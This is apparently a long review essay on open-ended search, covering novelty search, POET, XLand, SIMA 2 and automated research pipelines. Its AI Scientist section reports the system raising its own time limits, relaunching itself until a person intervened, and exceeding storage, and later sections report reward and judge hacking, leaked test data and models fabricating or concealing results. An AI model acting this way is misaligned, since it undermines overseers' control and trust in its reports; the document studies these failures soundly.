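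Still, knowing the range may not help much if the important results are rare. If one run in a thousand produces a certain ability, 40 trial runs will miss it about 96% of the time (0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.96). Picbreeder produced its skull once, and a designer who had watched 40 similar communities would probably not have listed a skull among the likely results.

### How far the designer's choices limit the search

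Novelty search has no goal, but it uses a behaviour description that a person usually writes. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) explains that designers have to tailor this description using what they already know about the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration and diversity the search achieves therefore depend on human input too. For example, a search that records only where a robot stops does not favour a robot that also does something clever along the way.

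A theoretical paper by Stephane Doncieux and others, *Novelty search*, makes the objection more precise. It argues that, in the long run, the algorithm behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. The algorithm can't sample that space directly, because it can only alter networks and then measure what they do. Instead, it repeatedly favours regions where it has found few behaviours so far.

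If a search samples outcomes uniformly, its designer can predict what it will eventually cover without knowing how it will get there. Suppose the reachable part of a maze consists of 2,500 small squares and each new robot is equally likely to finish in any of them. The chance that 10,000 robots all miss a given square is then (1 − 1/2,500)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. Real runs will depart from this model, particularly early on.

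The model doesn't carry over to an unbounded space, because no uniform distribution exists on one. Wiegand (2020), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, tested a simplified version of novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space and found that it could stop spreading outwards within 500 generations. The archive kept gaining points, but they mostly filled gaps in the region it already occupied. Wiegand concludes that novelty search has the implicit objective of building an archive that covers the space with well-separated points. His version measured distances between the candidates' genes instead of their behaviours, so the result shows that novelty search can converge, but not how often it does in practice.

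These results limit only what the search will do as measured by the behaviour description, and candidates can have abilities that the description doesn't capture. One of Lehman and Stanley's own experiments shows this. They divided the hard maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. With a two-by-two grid, the search could distinguish only four behaviours, but it still reliably produced robots that solved the maze. A designer who knew only the four categories would have known almost nothing about the navigation skills of the robots in them.

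The kind of compression matters too. Lehman and Stanley also tried describing each robot only by its distance from the exit, so robots in different parts of the maze could count as the same. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. The four-square grid was much cruder, but it preserved the stepping stones because it still distinguished distant places.

Novelty search can also increase abilities that are not part of the behaviour description. In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) measured evolvability, meaning how much of the reachable behaviour space an individual's mutated offspring cover, and how evenly. They tested novelty search on a simple mathematical problem, on the hard maze, and on a robotic arm pushing a ball. They made thousands of extra offspring from individuals in the population and counted the grid squares these reached, but did not use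 the results in the search. Evolvability rose and stayed high, even after the population had reached the edges of the space. This is probably because the least crowded places keep changing, which favours lineages whose offspring can move around the space easily.

That side effect is real and useful for any later search that starts from these networks, but it falls short of unintended generality. Maze robots evolved by novelty search explore unfamiliar mazes better than random controllers do, which is transfer within a domain. Robots evolved towards an ordinary objective transfer about equally well, so the skill does not seem to come from the absence of a goal.

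### Richer descriptions and learned judges

Defenders of the unpredictability claim can reply that a maze robot's final position describes unusually little of its behavior. Lehman and Stanley also tried recording a robot's position at 200 moments, a description of 400 numbers, and novelty search solved the hard maze about as well as before. If each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ possible descriptions. Most are impossible because a robot cannot jump across the maze, but any run could still sample only a tiny fraction of the rest. Knowing that the search would be uniform in the very long run therefore does little to help predict what it will find in a run of practical length.

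The software can also learn the description instead of getting it from a person, as in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space*. The designer then no longer directly controls what counts as different, and is less able to predict where the search will go.

However, a very rich space also contains an enormous number of differences that nobody cares about. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and proposes letting people help guide it. The robots that wandered away from the open maze are an example of the problem. The search therefore needs some way to recognise interesting differences. Picbreeder relied on people for this, and a foundation model might do it automatically.

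*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with vision-language models, which accept both images and text. Without instructions about what to make, the models chose pictures to breed from, published one after 20 generations, and rated each other's work. The results were less varied and striking than the human archive. Humans had bred a face into an eye, then a frog, and finally a car. The models reached a similar car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so most of their steps were between more closely related subjects.

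Having the models select images added little variety compared with random selection. Earle and colleagues measured how much the finished images varied in appearance and in the meaning of their captions. The scores were 0.614 and 0.696 when the models made every selection, and 0.610 and 0.700 when every selection was random, although the random archives did slightly worse at depicting recognisable objects. Giving the models many different personalities increased variety, with scores reaching 0.665 and 0.734 for a pool of 1,000. However, adding agents also increased the number of vague and noisy images in the archive, some of which the models may have selected because of quirks in their vision.

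The reply therefore rebuts the specific forecast that novelty search will cover a known space evenly, but it doesn't show that a search with a learned judge will find anything remarkable. Designers can also study the judge's preferences, for instance by showing the model thousands of pictures and recording which it picks. And a better judge doesn't change what the candidates are made of. A network that turns coordinates into colours can only draw pictures. The unpredictability claim is more plausible for searches that write programs, because that medium excludes very little.

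### What is inside a Picbreeder network

The skull that gradient descent reproduced gives another reason to think open-ended search might lead further than its outputs suggest. Kumar and colleagues, who include Lehman and Stanley, compared the network trained by gradient descent with the Picbreeder original. The two pictures look the same. Each network takes only the coordinates of a point as input, so the researchers could draw every neuron's activity as a picture and see how the network built the image.

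In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Kumar and colleagues call this a unified factored representation. It is unified because the network stores each regularity once and reuses it, and factored because it keeps independent features apart. The trained network has what they call a fractured entangled representation, a patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output. When they gradually changed single weights in the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture.

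Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery explains much of the difference between Picbreeder's networks and those trained by gradient descent. The skull's ancestors became symmetric long before any of them looked like a face, so later images inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the finished picture, without having to find the symmetry first. NEAT alone does not explain the difference, since Woolley and Stanley's target-driven runs also used NEAT and produced bloated networks. But Kumar and colleagues also point out that people like symmetry and tend to select it early, so the tidy structure may come more from Picbreeder's users than from the lack of an objective.

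If the finding holds more widely, test results may not predict what further search will produce, because two systems could pass exactly the same tests while one was a much better starting point. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in causal terms, as networks that agree on everything observed but disagree once someone intervenes. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) extends the comparison to continued learning, where a network often loses old skills as it acquires new ones.

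There is much less evidence about large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They admit that its representation may have become unified, or that it may just have had better coverage of such questions. They also say they are not trying to show that Picbreeder's search is better than conventional training.

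Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, looked for conditions under which gradient descent finds tidier structure by itself. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised most of its weights and retrained it, and some of the symmetry came back. They also developed a pruning method that removes neurons duplicating others in the same layer. They scored networks by the share of weights that could change slightly without making the image unrecognisable to a vision-language model. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on the skull, butterfly and apple, while theirs scored 0.18 to 0.28 with the best optimiser. The structure was strongest at a particular number of layers, which varied by image. Gradient descent never fully recovered the Picbreeder solution, but these results suggest that a good part of the difference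 lies in the shape of the network, which a designer can choose without running an open-ended search.

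## POET and XLand: systems that generate their own training problems

Lehman and Stanley's robots searched mazes that people had drawn. Brant and Stanley let the mazes evolve too, but their system rejected any maze that no current network could solve, and it did nothing to improve a network that had already solved one. In 2019, Wang, Lehman, Clune, Stanley and colleagues at Uber AI Labs tried to fix both problems. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* describes their algorithm, which invents obstacle courses and trains a separate walker for each one.

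### How POET works

The walkers are simulated two-legged robots that cross a two-dimensional landscape from left to right. Each uses a neural network with about 2,800 adjustable weights to turn 24 sensor readings into commands for four motors. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. To solve a course, it must reach the far end with at least 230 points.

A run begins with one flat course and an untrained network. POET trains the walkers continually and carries out the other steps at regular intervals:

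1. It picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes up to 512 altered copies, for instance with wider gaps or higher stumps.
2. It tests existing walkers on the copies and rejects any course where the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). It gives priority to the most novel of the rest. Once the number of active courses passes a limit, which was 20 in the main experiments, it retires the oldest.
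3. It trains each walker on its own course.
4. It tries every walker on all the other courses, both unchanged and after one training step. If a visitor beats the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

For training, POET uses a method called evolution strategies. It makes n = 512 randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and updates the weights θ by the rule

θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

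where εᵢ is the i-th random change, σ sets the size of the changes, E is the score and α is the learning rate. The weights therefore move towards the changes that scored well.

In one POET run, transfer to a course with stumps was a stepping stone to a better way of walking on flat ground. A walker trained only on flat ground had learned to move in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET replaced the crouching walker on the flat course with a copy of this upright one. The upright walker eventually scored 349 there, while the crouching walker, given the same amount of training without transfer, reached only 309.

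### Direct training and planned curricula

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same training method. The best scores from five attempts per course ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers typically learned to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping in front of an obstacle, so the score was a deceptive objective for walkers that started on a hard course.

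For a fairer comparison, the 2019 team wrote a program that let the walker practise on easier courses first. It started with flat ground and, whenever the walker did well enough, made the obstacles slightly harder in random steps towards the target course. It was allowed as much training as POET had used to reach that target. The team graded courses by whether they had very high stumps, very wide gaps or very rough ground. The program often succeeded on courses with one of these features but failed on those with two or three. Transfer was also essential to POET, since a version without it solved no course with all three.

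A year later, in *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tested a hand-designed curriculum that started with a completely flat version of the target landscape and restored its height in 50 equal steps. They chose 15 targets from the early, middle and late parts of five POET runs and made 300 attempts in all, with and without the curriculum, using two learning algorithms. These attempts solved some of the early targets but did significantly worse than POET on the later ones.

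However, as with the Picbreeder images, the researchers chose every target from results the search had already produced, so POET's success rate was 100% by construction. The experiments are good evidence that POET found routes to some courses that a direct approach misses. They don't show that POET could solve a hard course somebody else picked, and the 2019 paper says POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target.

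### Enhanced POET and its count of new courses

The original POET measured novelty by comparing obstacle settings such as gap width and stump height, so its designers had decided in advance how one course could differ from another. Enhanced POET instead compares how the walkers perform. It runs all current and archived walkers on a new course, treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal, ranks the walkers, and rescales the ranks to between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of rescaled ranks.

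Suppose five walkers rank as (0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5) on flat ground. If a course with stumps reverses their order, its distance from the flat course is √(1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ 1.58. A gentle slope that leaves the order unchanged has a distance of 0, however different it looks. The test is domain-general because it uses only a set of agents and their scores, with no information about stumps or slopes. On the original obstacle courses, it led to the same variety and difficulty as the hand-made measure but took about 82% more computation.

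This let the team describe landscapes in a much richer way. Each landscape comes from a small network like those that drew Picbreeder's pictures. The network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. These networks can grow, so in theory they can describe any landscape at any level of detail.

To check whether a run was still producing anything new, Wang and colleagues counted the novel environments it created and solved, a measure they call ANNECS. An environment counts only if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every walker the run had produced so far, and if some walker later solved it. The count for the original POET levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The count for Enhanced POET was still rising at 60,000, though slightly more slowly after 30,000 because harder environments took longer to solve.

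The count is useful because it excludes both repeats and impossible courses, but it doesn't measure how much one course differs from another or how many courses a single walker can handle. If a walker could cross any landscape, the count would stop rising, because every new course would be too easy. A steadily rising count therefore depends partly on the walkers' failure to generalise. When the team tested walkers from one run on that run's first 80 courses, all were specialists and struggled even on many courses older than their own.

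### XLand and AdA

DeepMind deliberately aimed for generality when it built XLand, a 3D game world in which the rules change from one task to the next. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player and the other players' behavior. Goals combine simple relations such as being near, seeing or holding something. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. About 200 such relations yield more than 10³⁷ different two-player games, and even a small world has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

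A generator written by the researchers proposes tasks, and a filter keeps those that suit the agent's current level. The agent and a player that acts at random each try a proposed task ten times. The agent trains on the task only if the random player does badly and the agent usually beats it but rarely gets a high score. This is close to POET's rule, but one network trains on all the accepted tasks. DeepMind trained several such agents at once, each with its own filter settings. In the later stages, one agent could replace another only if it was at least as good at three points in the distribution of scores, including one near the bottom, and better at one or more. An agent that mastered some games but failed at the rest therefore couldn't replace one that scored higher near the bottom.

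The main test had 11,746 tasks that the agent had never seen. It earned some reward on 95% of them, and the researchers concluded that the others were impossible even for people. This is a weak measure of ability, because an agent needed to satisfy its goal for only one of 900 time steps to earn some reward. A stricter measure expressed its scores as a percentage of the best that a set of earlier agents could achieve. The agent's median score was 112%, and it scored at least 82% on nine tenths of the games.

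Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of which their generator would rarely or never produce. The agent could play hide and seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. In one task it had to reach a ledge with no ramp, something it had never needed to do in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up. The researchers could not tell whether it was looking for a ramp or moving objects around because nothing else had worked.

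In other tasks it never earned any reward:

- It fell into a chasm and got stuck, instead of building a bridge. The training worlds had no places from which a player could not escape.
- It could not build several ramps in a row to climb more than one floor.
- It could not lead another player to a particular spot, although that player was following it.

The agent learned to do an easier version of the last task after thirty minutes of extra training. Across a selection of the hand-written tasks, such training raised its average from 39% to 77% of the maximum score. New agents given the same amount of training reached only 9%. The earlier training had given the agent a good starting point for tasks it could not yet do well.

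DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out the rules of each task for itself. XLand 2.0, the new version of the game world, adds rules such as "if the yellow sphere touches the black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears", and can hide some of them from the player. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) puts the number of possible tasks above 10⁴⁰. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and because its weights stay fixed during the test, it can improve only by using what it remembers from those attempts. On unfamiliar tasks written by hand, it improved within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players.

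AdA did better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. But varied tasks were not enough without a suitable architecture. With a standard recurrent network as its memory, AdA could not learn to adapt on these tasks at all.

### Why POET's walkers stayed narrow

The number of possible tasks explains little of the difference. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits, but adding them is a single skill. Enhanced POET can likewise generate an endless variety of landscapes, but in all of them the walker's task is to move right without falling over.

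XLand's goals vary, and the agent receives the current goal as an input, so no single fixed behaviour works for all of them. The goals also share parts. Agents got better at hide and seek without practising it, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that they learned the skills in other games, such as those where a player has to keep an opponent in sight. Other players add variety too, because their behaviour changes with their own goals. AdA's tasks have hidden rules that differ from task to task, so an agent cannot memorise them and benefits from learning how to experiment.

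Besides having different task spaces, POET and XLand train their agents differently. Each POET walker trains on one course at a time, with the obstacles in the same places on every attempt. POET copies a walker to another course if it does well there, but the copy then specialises in its new course. POET doesn't reward a walker for being good at many courses, whereas XLand trains one network on tasks from across its task space and selects for breadth.

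This difference probably explains much of the walkers' narrowness. Wang and colleagues suggested that a future POET could encourage generality by combining the scores from several courses. Training a single network on all of POET's landscapes would show how much the task space matters, but neither POET paper includes that experiment. Such a network might well become a good general walker, but its training would not reward learning anything like hide and seek.

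### Tasks written as code and generated worlds

Both POET and XLand filter tasks for the right level of difficulty, but a task can be learnable and still pointless. An agent might spend its whole training picking up the same three objects in slightly different arrangements. *OMNI* (2023) addresses this by prompting a foundation model to pick out the learnable tasks that people would find interesting. Agents trained on these tasks did better than agents trained on random tasks or on whichever tasks they were currently improving at.

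*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by having a foundation model write new environments as code. This makes the space of possible tasks far larger, because code can describe anything a computer can simulate. In practice, the system's exploration depends on which environments the model can write and which it rates as interesting.

Google DeepMind's SIMA team used foundation models for almost every part of the process. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents an agent that plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and operating a simulated keyboard and mouse. The team trained a version of Gemini, Google's foundation model, mostly on recordings of people playing, and then with reinforcement learning. The training helped, since without it the same model succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks in the training games, and a larger Gemini model at 7.0%.

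SIMA 2 could also do a fair amount in games it had not trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor, which did not use Gemini. Some of this breadth came from Gemini, its foundation model. For example, SIMA 2 could follow instructions in French or Mandarin although all its gameplay training was in English. SIMA 2 also lost some of Gemini's abilities, scoring about 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test.

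The self-improvement experiments are closer to open-ended search. One Gemini model sets tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, another Gemini model watches the video and scores each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts. The team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game outside the original training set. SIMA 2 initially reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds it passed all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players.

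These scores came from the same Gemini-based judge that had provided the training signal, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what the judge scores highly. The scores alone cannot rule out this form of objective hacking. After a second run, in which Gemini also chose the tasks, people tested the agent more independently by giving it instructions and watching how far it could get in the game. It progressed much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

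The team also used Genie 3, a model that generates a realistic 3D world from a description and updates it as the player moves. SIMA 2 practised in generated cities and improved on most tasks when tested in generated natural landscapes. This is close to a fair test of what the search added, and it showed real transfer, though the same kind of judge scored the results and most tasks involved finding and walking to an object.

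### How far the encoding limits what can emerge

An environment encoding is the format in which a system describes its tasks, such as POET's list of obstacle settings or XLand's language of relations. The encoding limits what an agent has reason to learn. The original POET had a maximum gap width and stump height, and Wang and colleagues expected that a run could eventually "max out" the difficulty. Enhanced POET removed those maximums, but its walkers still have the same body. Its designers expect the number of new courses to level off once the walkers have solved every kind of landscape that body can cross.

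The agent's inputs and outputs set a firmer limit. A POET walker can only send signals to four motors, so no run, however long, will produce a walker that writes software. An XLand agent can only move around, handle objects and use its gadgets. A designer could rule out most worrying abilities by reading either system's description, even though nobody could have predicted the trick with the slab.

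It is less clear that an encoding limits the agent's general habits. XLand's agents became more likely to avoid conflict as training went on. The researchers tested this in a game where an agent could use either of two spheres, while the other player needed a particular one. The more training agents had, the more often they left the contested sphere alone, although this did not earn them more reward on average. No one had asked for this behaviour, and the language of relations has no term for it. This small example shows that knowing every task in advance would not be enough to predict how an agent will behave in them.

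These limits are much weaker in newer systems. A task written as code can be about nearly anything, including writing more code. SIMA 2 controls 96 keys and a mouse, which is all people need for most office work, and it understands language because it is built on Gemini. Self-modifying coding agents work in code, which is similarly unrestricted, though most still practise on a fixed set of tasks.

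*SIMA 2* lists several weaknesses, including a short memory and difficulty with long tasks. None of these limits of the 2025 system follows from how it describes tasks or controls a computer. The team has paired SIMA 2 with a larger Gemini model that gives it instructions, and with this help it built a campfire by following a diagram. The team expects newer versions of Gemini to make the pair more capable without changes to the rest of the system.

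## The AI Scientist: automated research pipelines

SIMA 2 practised tasks that another model had set. In automated research pipelines, a foundation model similarly proposes a scientific question, then writes code to investigate it and writes up the result. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first pipeline to cover the whole process in machine learning, from the idea to a finished paper and its review. The team came from the company Sakana AI and several universities, and included Jeff Clune, who had proposed AI-generating algorithms five years earlier.

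### How the first version works

A person first supplies a template, which is a small program that already trains a model, together with plotting code and a blank paper. The 2024 team wrote three. One was for diffusion models (which generate data by removing noise), one for small language models, and one for "grokking", in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has memorised its training data. The pipeline then goes through five steps:

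1. **Ideas.** A language model proposes a research idea after reading an archive of earlier ones. It adds an experimental plan and its own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility.
2. **Novelty check.** The model searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
3. **Experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments, revising the plan after each. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error and can try again up to four times.
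4. **Writing.** Aider fills in the paper section by section from its notes and plots, then searches for references.
5. **Review.** GPT-4o scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The AI Scientist produced papers for about $10 to $15 each and reviewed them for at most 50 cents each. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it produced 38 complete papers from 51 ideas about diffusion. Its automated reviewer gave them an average score of 3.8 out of 10. The highest score was 6, roughly the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

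The papers also contained errors that a careful researcher would not make. One described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement and named the wrong hardware. Some of the language-modelling ideas scored well by leaking later text to a model that was supposed to predict it, a form of objective hacking.

In principle, the pipeline adds finished papers and their reviews to the archive, so later ideas can build on earlier findings. But in the 2024 experiments, the team generated ideas without waiting for the reviews so that it could run more work in parallel. New ideas could therefore build on old ideas, but not on experimental results. Different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas. These runs barely tested the pipeline's open-ended design. In a University of British Columbia press release, *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its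 own scientific research* (2026), Clune still described a system that builds on its own discoveries as something for further research.

### Version 2 and peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed the templates. The second version starts from a broad topic, drafts an idea as an abstract, writes its code from scratch, and uses a vision-language model to check its plots.

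The system's experiments form a tree in which each node is a program with its results. It works on several nodes at once, debugging those that fail and refining the promising ones. The search has four stages: a basic prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests that remove or change one component at a time. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and the next stage starts from that node alone. Unlike the archive in novelty search, this process loses any stepping stone that looks poor at the end of a stage.

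With the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR 2025, another leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. The team withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. That paper described a training method that was meant to help networks recombine familiar parts but had not worked. When Yamada and colleagues examined the code, they found an overlap of about 57% between the training and test data, which could make the results unreliable. They judged that none of the three papers was good enough for a main conference.

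People selected heavily from the system's output. The team chose three of about 40 ideas, ran each several times, and submitted the best manuscript from each. The team correctly points out that nobody edited the papers and that the system would have produced them without this selection, at greater total cost. But because of the selection, we can't tell from the experiment how often a single run succeeds. The workshop also accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers.

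In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, Lu, Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline with models released over about two years and found that newer models produced better papers. Scores also rose when the tree search had more nodes. The team scored the papers with its own automated reviewer, which agreed with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. However, it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. The trend may well be real, since the same lenient reviewer scored every model's papers, but the absolute scores are weak evidence of the papers' quality.

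Other systems have gone further in peer review. Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) report in *SciIntegrity-Bench* that a paper by an AI system called Zochi was accepted at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, and ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions.

### Changes to its own run limits

The first version ran with very little isolation from the rest of the computer, and Lu and colleagues describe several unplanned actions it took. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching itself, and a person had to intervene. In another, it saved a copy of the model at every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. It also imported unfamiliar software libraries.

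The time-limit edits can be explained without any motive beyond finishing the task. The pipeline passed a time-out to the coding assistant as an error to fix, and raising the limit can remove the error just as faster code can. The same tendency to remove errors was sometimes useful. In one template, the team had forgotten to create a folder for the results, and every successful run included a fix. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the time-limit episode, describes the setting as a controlled sandbox with fixed time limits, but a time limit is a weak control if the program it applies to can change it.

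Like the surprises in digital evolution, these events were unforeseen but are not evidence of unintended generality, because the system was using the programming skills its designers had chosen the model for.

To sandbox the system strictly, Lu and colleagues recommended running it in a container (an isolated software environment), blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and limiting storage. They also advised checking the code by hand before trusting any results. *pAI/MSc* (2026), a later system for research on machine learning theory, offers an optional container for the whole pipeline, but doesn't require one for each experiment or have a person review generated code before it runs. Its documentation warns against treating it as a hardened sandbox.

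### Later tests of research quality

A convincing manuscript is weak evidence of sound research if nobody checks the code behind it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference checking the code makes. Using a set-up called ResearchArena, they gave three general-purpose coding agents a research field and short guidelines, and left the rest to the agents. Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields of computer science, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

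An automated reviewer first scored only the manuscripts. Then the three agents reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers inspected everything by hand.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
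| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too small experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

When the automated reviewer scored the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's average fell between those of rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) human papers at ICLR 2025. The reviewer barely distinguished the two groups of human papers, which human reviewers had scored 5.02 and 6.54 on average. After the full inspection, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading venue.

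Codex also ran on eight faster chips instead of a single slower one, and its papers did not improve. The Nature paper found that more computation helps, but in that study the extra computation went into trying more versions of an experiment, and the judge read only the finished paper. Codex had faster hardware for the same kind of work, and its reviewers could open the files.

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) compared six research systems, including both versions of the AI Scientist. Each system received short specifications based on eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, a major machine learning conference. Of the 48 attempts, 37 produced a paper long enough to review. An automated panel accepted ten, none from version 2 of the AI Scientist. Human experts read those ten and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations.

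The true rate may be higher, because the experts judged the manuscripts without verifying the experiments. CycleResearcher, which had the lowest rate at 33%, doesn't run any experiments. On the other hand, most of the systems used GPT-4o or o3-mini, which were old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the same pipelines could do with current models.

### Integrity when a task is impossible

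*SciIntegrity-Bench* tests whether a model will report that it can't complete a research task. Yang and colleagues wrote 33 scenarios in which that is the only honest response. One asks for a maintenance report based on a sensor file that contains column headings but no data. They ran every scenario on seven models, using the same simple agent with tools for code and files, for a total of 231 runs.

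The overall failure rate was 34.2%. In 15.6% of runs, human annotators found explicit misconduct, such as inventing data and presenting it as real. The other failures involved poor or incomplete methods but no misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed misconduct in one scenario and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12. No model tuned on the test data or reported only favourable metrics, although the scenarios gave them the opportunity. The models did much worse when data were missing or when they could not follow an instruction about which tool to use.

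The instructions in these runs forbade the agent to stop or report failure. Yang and colleagues repeated the missing-data scenarios three times with and without these instructions. The models made up data about equally often, in 57% of runs with the instructions and 56% without them, but they concealed this in 20.6% of runs with the instructions and 3.2% without them. The first AI Scientist also sometimes invented a table of results for experiments it had not run, after an early prompt required it always to include certain extra experiments. The team solved this by telling it to report only results it had observed.

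The 34.2% figure does not estimate how often automated research is dishonest, since ordinary projects can usually be completed. Each type of misconduct also had only three scenarios. The comparison with and without pressure is more informative, because it shows that a small change in a scaffold's instructions can greatly affect whether people find out about a problem. Changing the instructions doesn't seem to remove the underlying tendency, which probably comes from the model. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) therefore tests the models themselves, on 18 types of misconduct.

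### How much generality the pipeline adds

The AI Scientist can work on quite different topics, but most of this breadth comes from its foundation model. It isn't designed to retrain the model or rewrite the pipeline, so it ends a run with much the same abilities it had at the start, apart from whatever its archive and notes add to the prompts.

The results also depend heavily on the model. On the diffusion template, the average score was 3.8 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.3 with Llama 3.1. In the Nature study, the model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in paper scores. In ResearchArena, Claude Code with a minimal scaffold scored higher on the manuscript-only review than FARS, a specialised research pipeline that reportedly cost over $1,000 per paper. This also suggests that the model matters, but the two systems may have used different models, so the comparison doesn't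 isolate the effect of the scaffold.

The scaffold matters somewhat. Version 2 can work on topics that have no template, and a larger tree search improved its scores. But removing the templates mainly let the system use knowledge the model already had. Evidence of added generality would have to show that running the pipeline makes the system better at something other than research, and none of these studies tests that. The system's breadth was also intended, since its designers were aiming for a broad research system.

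Because such a system depends on its model, its abilities are harder to bound in advance. Anyone can replace the model with a newer one, and the same pipeline may then do things it could not do before. A limit based on the pipeline's code alone would not account for this. The AI Scientist also does research on machine learning, so its results could in principle feed back into building better models. AlphaEvolve and systems that automate the later stages of model training come closer to such a loop.

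### Carrying out research and choosing it

According to an essay by Anthropic, AI is much further along in turning a given question into experiments and reliable results than in deciding which questions are worth researching. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) take up this view in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. The essay reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, while people still set the research direction.

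Chen and colleagues divide the remaining difficulty into two problems. The first is checking whether a result is correct, which tests and proof checkers can do for some kinds of work. The second is deciding what is worth checking. A proof checker can't help with this because it accepts any valid proof, whether the theorem is trivial or important.

The AI Scientist illustrates the second problem. It rated one of its diffusion ideas 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty, but its own reviewer gave the finished paper a 5 and rejected it. Its novelty check was also lenient, passing 49 of 51 diffusion ideas with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and all 51 grokking ideas with GPT-4o. The Nature paper lists naive and underdeveloped ideas among the common failures. *AI-Supervisor* (2026), which describes a system that automates research supervision, still recommends human judgment for choosing topics and reviewing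 the final paper.

Some evidence supports the other side. Version 2 came up with the idea for its successful paper from the workshop's theme alone, although people picked that idea from the list. The agents in ResearchArena also chose their own projects within a field, and their preferences differed even though they had the same guidelines. About 87% of Codex's papers were empirical studies, while 79% of Kimi Code's proposed new methods. This shows that each agent's choices are consistent, but doesn't establish that they are good choices.

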